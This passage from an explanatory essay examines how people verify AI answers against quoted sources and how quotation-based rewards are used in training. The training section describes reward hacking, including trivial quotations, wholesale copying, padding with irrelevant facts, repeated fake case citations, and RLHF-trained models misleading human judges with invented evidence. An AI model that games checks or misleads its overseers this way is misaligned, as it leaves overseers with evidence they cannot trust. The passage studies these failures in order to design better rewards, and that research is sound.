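Faster checking is not necessarily more accurate. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), 60 people checked AI-written summaries of basketball games against tables of statistics. The researchers had changed a number slightly in some of the summaries. In half of the summaries each person saw, hovering over a number showed its source in the table. This cut the average checking time by 20%, and people felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at finding the errors. Given enough time, a reader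 can find the right entry in a table without help. In a long document, people may give up before they find the passage, so a pointer could also improve accuracy there, but no experiment described here tests that directly.

### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

People can also spend a long time checking and still end up more confident in an error. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes without using other AI systems. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up.

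GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. After their research, participants were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer without checking. On average, their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose during the research even when that answer was wrong, though less than when it was right.

Participants' notes suggest this happened because many took the absence of a contradiction as confirmation. One, whose confidence in a wrong answer had grown, wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The suggestions were little help, since experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for wrong answers would lead a non-expert towards the correct one.

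It can be reasonable to grow more confident after finding no contradiction, but only if the search would probably have found one. Let *a* be the reader's confidence before the search and *d* the chance that the search would expose a wrong answer. If the search never contradicts a right answer, the reader's confidence after finding nothing should be

*a* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)].

For a reader who starts at 75%, this gives:

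| Chance that the search would expose a wrong answer | Confidence after finding no contradiction |
|---|---|
| 5% | 76% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 90% | 97% |

A reader who follows this rule will become more confident in some wrong answers but less confident in wrong answers on average. In the middle row, the search exposes half of the wrong answers, so confidence in those falls to zero. Confidence in the other half rises to 86%, so the average falls from 75% to 43%. The participants' average rose instead, which suggests that they overestimated what their searches could reveal.

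A reader who sees only the passages a system supplies is usually close to the first row when the error is an omission. In the trial report, nothing in the sentence about patients under 40 suggests that the drug failed overall, so a doctor who finds no problem with it has learned almost nothing about the rest of the report. It would help to ask whether the supplied passages could have looked the same if the answer were wrong. If so, finding no problem in them should barely change the doctor's mind.

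Recchia and colleagues caution that these results may not apply when checking is easier. Their participants were non-experts facing specialised questions, and nobody had pointed them to the right passage. A relevant quotation in plain language would make checking easier, but noticing what is missing would still be difficult.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, one of the five successes that Fok and Weld list. In that study, people who could talk to a language model answered questions better than either people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people did best when they sent the model no messages, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy can produce better results than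 either the person or the model alone without anyone detecting a mistake, but it offers no protection on questions that only the model can answer. It also does not explain the study's results on long stories, which people had not read beforehand and had only five minutes to consult.

### What checking costs

The figures in this example are made up. Suppose an overseer has to check 100 claims, each with a 30-word quotation from a different 8,000-word source. Twenty of the claims are wrong or misleading. The overseer can spot the problem in ten of them from the quotation alone, in another five by reading the 300 words around it, and in the last five only by reading a distant part of the source.

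The overseer reads 240 words a minute and needs 30 seconds to judge each 30-word claim. The overseer notices 90% of the errors that can be detected from the quotation or the text around it, and 70% of those that can be detected only from a distant passage, because attention fades in a long document.

| What the overseer reads | Minutes per claim | Hours for 100 claims | Errors missed, out of 20 |
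|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation alone | 0.75 | 1.25 | 11 |
| Quotation and surroundings | 2 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Whole source | 34 | 57 | 3 |

Reading the text around each quotation takes about two hours more than reading the quotations alone and catches 4.5 more errors, or one every 28 minutes. Reading every source in full takes another 53 hours and catches 3.5 more, or one every 15 hours. Full reading could still be worthwhile for a decision about surgery, but hardly for a gardening question.

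Reading the whole source takes less time per claim when many claims come from it, because the overseer has to read it only once. With these figures, it becomes quicker than reading the text around each quotation at about 25 claims per source.

The table also leaves out false alarms, which occur when the quotation for a sound claim is too short to support all of it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues often found such quotations. If 40 of the 80 sound claims had them, an overseer who otherwise read only quotations would have to read the text around each one, which would add 50 minutes. Longer quotations would avoid some of this work but take longer to read. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes how a cited sentence can be mostly irrelevant and still not identify its subject.

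These figures also assume that the overseer reads everything. Suppose instead that the system links to whole sources and people open 26% of them, as in the experiment with Theta. Even if they read every source they open in full, they will catch only about 4.4 of the 20 errors. If the system displayed quotations beside the claims, people who read them all would catch nine errors, and people who read only half would still catch more than they would with links.

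## Using quotation checks as a training reward

Readers open only a small share of the sources behind AI answers, but a program can check every quotation, including during training. In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, software scores each answer, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. A string match between each quotation and its source can supply part of this score, which is called the reward. The main danger is reward hacking, in which the model learns to score well without doing what the developer wanted.

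### Why an exact match is attractive

Many recent experiments use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same question. If *R* is an answer's reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, the answer's advantage is

*A* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

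Training with a reward requires many scores, so a slow check holds up training. VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence, took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by running language models on 32 powerful graphics processors. A string search takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. It also gives the same result every time, and persuasive wording doesn't affect it. A judge model might give higher scores to answers with a confident tone, and training would then teach the model to sound confident.

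An exact-match check rewards only copying. *EAGER* (2026), a method for extracting events from text, gives a model a "groundedness" reward for the share of its extracted words that appear in the input. This reward doesn't depend on whether the model has identified the right type of event, so a model could label a wedding as an attack and still get the full reward.

Training can also teach a model to exploit gaps in the matching rule. If the program accepts ellipses, a model might rarely use one to skip a "not" at first, but it could learn to do so regularly if that earns a higher reward.

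### Quote-Tuning

Quote-Tuning trains a model to quote from memory. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) wanted models to quote Wikipedia more, since most models see it in training, so that readers would have less to verify.

The method needs a fast way to test whether Wikipedia contains a string. It uses a Bloom filter, a row of *m* bits that all start at 0. To add a string, software runs it through *k* hash functions, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets those bits to 1. To test a string, it looks at the string's *k* positions. If any bit is 0, nobody added the string. If all are 1, somebody probably did, although other strings may have set the same bits. After *n* additions, the chance of such a false match is about

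(1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*.

With ten bits per string and seven hash functions, this is about 0.8%.

Software then calculates a QUIP score, the share of a text's 25-character sequences that the corpus contains. A text of *L* characters has *L* − 24 such sequences. If the corpus held only the trial report, the scores would be:

| Text | Sequences | Found | QUIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug did not reduce relapse overall. Do not take it." | 32 | 17 | 53% |
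| "The drug did reduce relapse overall." | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| "In patients under 40, relapse fell from 30% to 18%." | 27 | 27 | 100% |

QUIP is good at catching a missing "not" in a short text because every sequence in the altered sentence spans the gap, but the same deletion in a 400-character passage would leave a score of about 94%. The misleading subgroup result scores 100%.

Zhang, Marone and colleagues used QUIP to build pairs of better and worse answers:

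1. The model wrote 32 answers to each of 20,000 questions that people had typed into Google.
2. Software looked for pairs whose QUIP scores differed by more than 10 percentage points and whose lengths differed by less than 10%.
3. If several pairs qualified, it kept the one with the highest average score. If none did, it dropped the question.
4. Training taught the model to prefer the answer with the higher score.

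The last step used direct preference optimisation (DPO). For an answer *y*, let *r*(*y*) be the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original. DPO minimises

−log *s*(*β*[*r*(better answer) − *r*(worse answer)]),

where *s* is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly training holds the new model to the original.

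The table shows average QUIP scores for Llama 2 7B Chat on new Google questions and on the Reddit questions in ELI5, a dataset not used in training.

| Method | Google questions | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.9% | 26.8% |
| Prompt to rely on Wikipedia | 36.2% | 28.0% |
| Best of 32 answers by QUIP | 50.4% | 37.6% |
| Quote-Tuning | 54.5% | 41.4% |

When asked who had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, the original model named LeBron James. The trained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, and its QUIP score was 60.6%, up from 3.9%. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, though the share of informative answers fell slightly. For example, when asked whether rats are good at cooking, the trained model replied that it had no information about their cooking abilities. The overall gain probably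 reflects Wikipedia's accuracy, since quoting an unreliable corpus would earn the same reward.

The method makes copying more common but still gives an overseer little evidence. A sequence of 25 characters is only four or five words, and an answer can join fragments from several articles without naming any of them. Zhang, Marone and colleagues acknowledge that QUIP does not distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones, and they leave rewards for completeness and usefulness to future work.

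### Rewards for citations and evidence

Other rewards measure whether a model cites real sources, whether they support its claims, or whether it found the right evidence.

*DR Tulu* (2025), a method for training research assistants, combines the first two. Software calculates the share of citation identifiers that exist in the system's store of snippets. A judge model then gives each cited claim 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) weights its judge's verdicts at 0.6 and format at 0.4, so a well-formatted answer can earn some reward even if its citations support nothing. Its judge also counts a claim as fully supported if the snippet supports "most information" in it. When models answered from clinical guidelines, the most common fault was a detail missing from the quotation, which this reward would often fail to penalize.

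*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives a reward of 0.5 for a correct statement, plus 0.5 if its citation is correct or minus 0.5 if it is incorrect. A model therefore earns a higher expected reward by leaving out any citation with less than a 50% chance of being correct. This means fewer bad citations, but it also removes errors that could have warned the reader that a statement might be unsupported.

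Some rewards compare the model's evidence with an answer key. *GRACE* (2026) uses ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If the key contains the trial report's first sentence and the model quotes it without "not", the quotation matches six of its seven words. Precision is 6/6 and recall is 6/7, so the *F*1 score is 0.92, even though a string match would give the quotation zero.

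*Veri-R1* (2025) scores evidence by dividing the number of items that the model and the key share by the number that appear in either. If the key contains both sentences of the report, quoting only the second scores 1/2. The model also gets full credit for its verdict on a claim only if it finds all the evidence in the key. This penalises omission directly, but only for questions with such a key.

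*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model to find the paper that an author cited in a given passage. The model must choose a paper it has retrieved from a scholarly index, so it can't invent one. It earns the reward when its choice matches the author's, but the reward does not test whether the paper supports the author's statement.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li et al., 2026) also checks the reasoning that leads to an answer. A verifier model judges whether each step uses only evidence needed for the question. In a successful answer, steps that pass this check get full credit and the others get less. In an unsuccessful answer, steps that fail it get most of the penalty.

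The reward for the final answer depends on how the model performed before training. If it was right with probability *x* and gave a wrong answer with probability *y*, a correct answer earns *y*, a refusal to answer an answerable question earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −*x*. Answering has a higher expected reward than refusing if the chance of being right is above *x* / (*x* + *y*). For a model that started at 60% right and 30% wrong, the threshold is 67%.

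Compared with other reinforcement learning methods, FaithRL reduced wrong answers by an average of 4.7 percentage points and raised correct ones by 1.6. But a step that uses only the subgroup result would pass the verifier if that result is part of the required evidence. The omission lowers the model's reward only if it leads to a wrong final answer.

### How models satisfy the reward without informing the overseer

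If a reward checks only that quotations are exact, a model can easily earn it with trivial phrases. It could quote "The drug" after every claim and pass every check. GopherCite's training penalised very short quotations for this reason. Also checking that each quotation supports its claim helps, but the model can then pass by copying a sentence and claiming nothing beyond it.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured this effect. Their reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checker model found supported by the retrieved passages. In one set of answers labelled by people, 1.9% of copied sentences lacked support, compared with 12.2% of those the models had written themselves. Let *s*₁ be the share of copied sentences with support, *s*₂ the share of self-written ones with support, and *ρ* the share of sentences that are copied. The reward is

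*R* = *s*₂ + *ρ*(*s*₁ − *s*₂).

With these figures, copying every sentence would raise the reward from 87.8% to 98.1% without making the model's own sentences any more accurate.

The table shows the results of training Qwen3.5-9B. "Words copied" counts exact matches of at least five words. A sentence is "empty" if the question alone would support it, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

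| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

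The first reward made the model copy more and say much less. Each penalty then pushed it towards refusals and empty sentences. Pham and colleagues instead reward only sentences that the model wrote itself, that add information beyond the question and that the passages support. Across four models and five sets of questions, this cut the error rate in the models' own informative sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%.

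An overseer who wants quotations has no reason to discourage copying. Pham and colleagues note that ordinary support rewards already produce verbatim text. But the fall in accuracy from 45.5% to 27.6% shows that copied answers can leave out what the user needed.

A model can also pad an answer with claims that are true but irrelevant. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked an early version of their model "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. If *F* of an answer's *T* claims have support, their full reward is

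*F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ*·*b*,

where *b* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise, and *λ* and *μ* are now weights. They trained models with different parts of this reward:

| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
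| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The evaluating judge rated the version with the most supported claims lowest. The relevance term largely fixed this but slightly reduced precision.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this method and four others. On a common set of tests, they found almost no significant improvement over the untrained model. One method, designed for short questions, reduced long answers to a single word. In their version of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method, 36% of biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. That version used only a tenth of the original training, so its results do not show that the full method fails.

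Rewarding completeness has the opposite problem, because a model can quote a whole page and make the decisive sentence hard to find. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained a model on medical questions, each with a list of points that a good answer should include. When the reward measured only coverage of these points, answers became long and less accurate, and a judge preferred them to the original model's answers only 10.6% of the time. When the reward also required each sentence to be correct and necessary, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 68.0% of the time, and coverage was similar.

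Ryu and colleagues measure necessity by giving each point on the list one unit of credit and dividing that unit equally among the sentences that address the point. The same rule would work for quotations. If a system quoted the subgroup result from five places in a paper, each quotation would get a fifth of the credit.

Finally, a model can learn to produce whatever the grader counts as evidence. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose reward encouraged citations. The average number of citation patterns per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. Software found 12 case names in 84 test answers. All 12 passed a format check, and five were "Boxx v. Long". Some of the others may be shortened names of real cases, so they would need to be looked up before being called invented. Searching a case database would catch invented names, but a model could then learn to cite real cases that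 have little to do with the question.

### Training on human approval

People can also reward misleading evidence. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers. They used two reward models that imitated human judgements, one trained on judges' decisions in an earlier debate experiment and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. The team then gave 35 people three minutes with the story to decide whether each answer was right.

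| Reward model | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

People approved of more answers after the training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The model had learned to defend wrong answers by making more consistent arguments, inventing convincing evidence and picking passages from the text. In one case, it invented statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. A string match could have caught only the invented quotations.

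Later work casts serious doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the original code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the story. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

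They then switched to Llama 3.1, gave both models the full story and made some smaller changes. Training with the general reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the new model but kept the old restrictions on the text, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the set-ups and did not repeat the study with people.

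In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defend hiding the story from the reward model. They argue that people with little time cannot check long texts either, and that debate experiments also hide the story. But judges in those experiments saw verified quotations and usually heard from an opponent. Wen and colleagues' reward model had neither, so it had little basis for telling a correct argument from a plausible one. This is a reason for developers to give the grader the source, or at least a reliable check of what the model quotes from it.

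### A combined reward

A developer could combine a string match with tests of support and coverage. Let *M* be 1 if every quotation passes the match and 0 otherwise. Let *S* be the share of claims that their quotations strictly support, and *C* the weighted share of relevant facts that the quotations present. One possible reward is

*R* = *M* × 2*SC* / (*S* + *C*),

with *R* = 0 if *S* and *C* are both 0.

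Suppose a doctor asks whether the drug reduces relapse. As before, the overall result has a weight of 3 and the subgroup result a weight of 1. Two sample answers quote the report exactly:

- **Answer A** claims that relapse fell from 30% to 18% in patients under 40, and quotes the second sentence.
- **Answer B** claims that the drug did not reduce relapse overall, and quotes the first sentence. It then claims that the drug cut relapse from 30% to 18% in patients under 40, and quotes the second.

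Answer B's second claim fails the strict test because the second sentence does not mention the drug.

| Answer | *M* | *S* | *C* | Combined reward | Reward without coverage (*M* × *S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

If GRPO compared only these two answers, the combined reward would give A an advantage of −1 and B an advantage of +1. Dropping coverage would switch the signs, and training would teach the model to leave out the trial's main result. With coverage included, the model can still improve on B by writing "relapse fell" instead of "the drug cut relapse", which raises the reward to 1.

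The result depends on the facts' weights and on the scoring formula. If the two facts counted equally, A's coverage would be 0.5 and both answers would score 0.67. With the original weights but the weighted average (1 − *w*)*S* + *wC* as the formula, B would win only if *w* were above 0.4.

Multiplying by *M* prevents a model from offsetting an altered quotation with better work elsewhere in its answer. It also means that an error in the matching rule could reduce a good answer's reward to zero because of one stray asterisk. Because the formula has no penalty for length, a developer would need a word limit or a rule like Ryu and colleagues' division of credit.

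Support and coverage also need different graders. A judge of strict support should see only the claim and its quotations, so that it can't fill gaps from the rest of the source. A judge of coverage needs the whole source or a list of its relevant facts. Developers can choose training documents for which experts have written such a list, but the model may learn to cover only the kinds of facts those lists contain. Developers should therefore test the model on other kinds of documents, with graders that weren't used in training.
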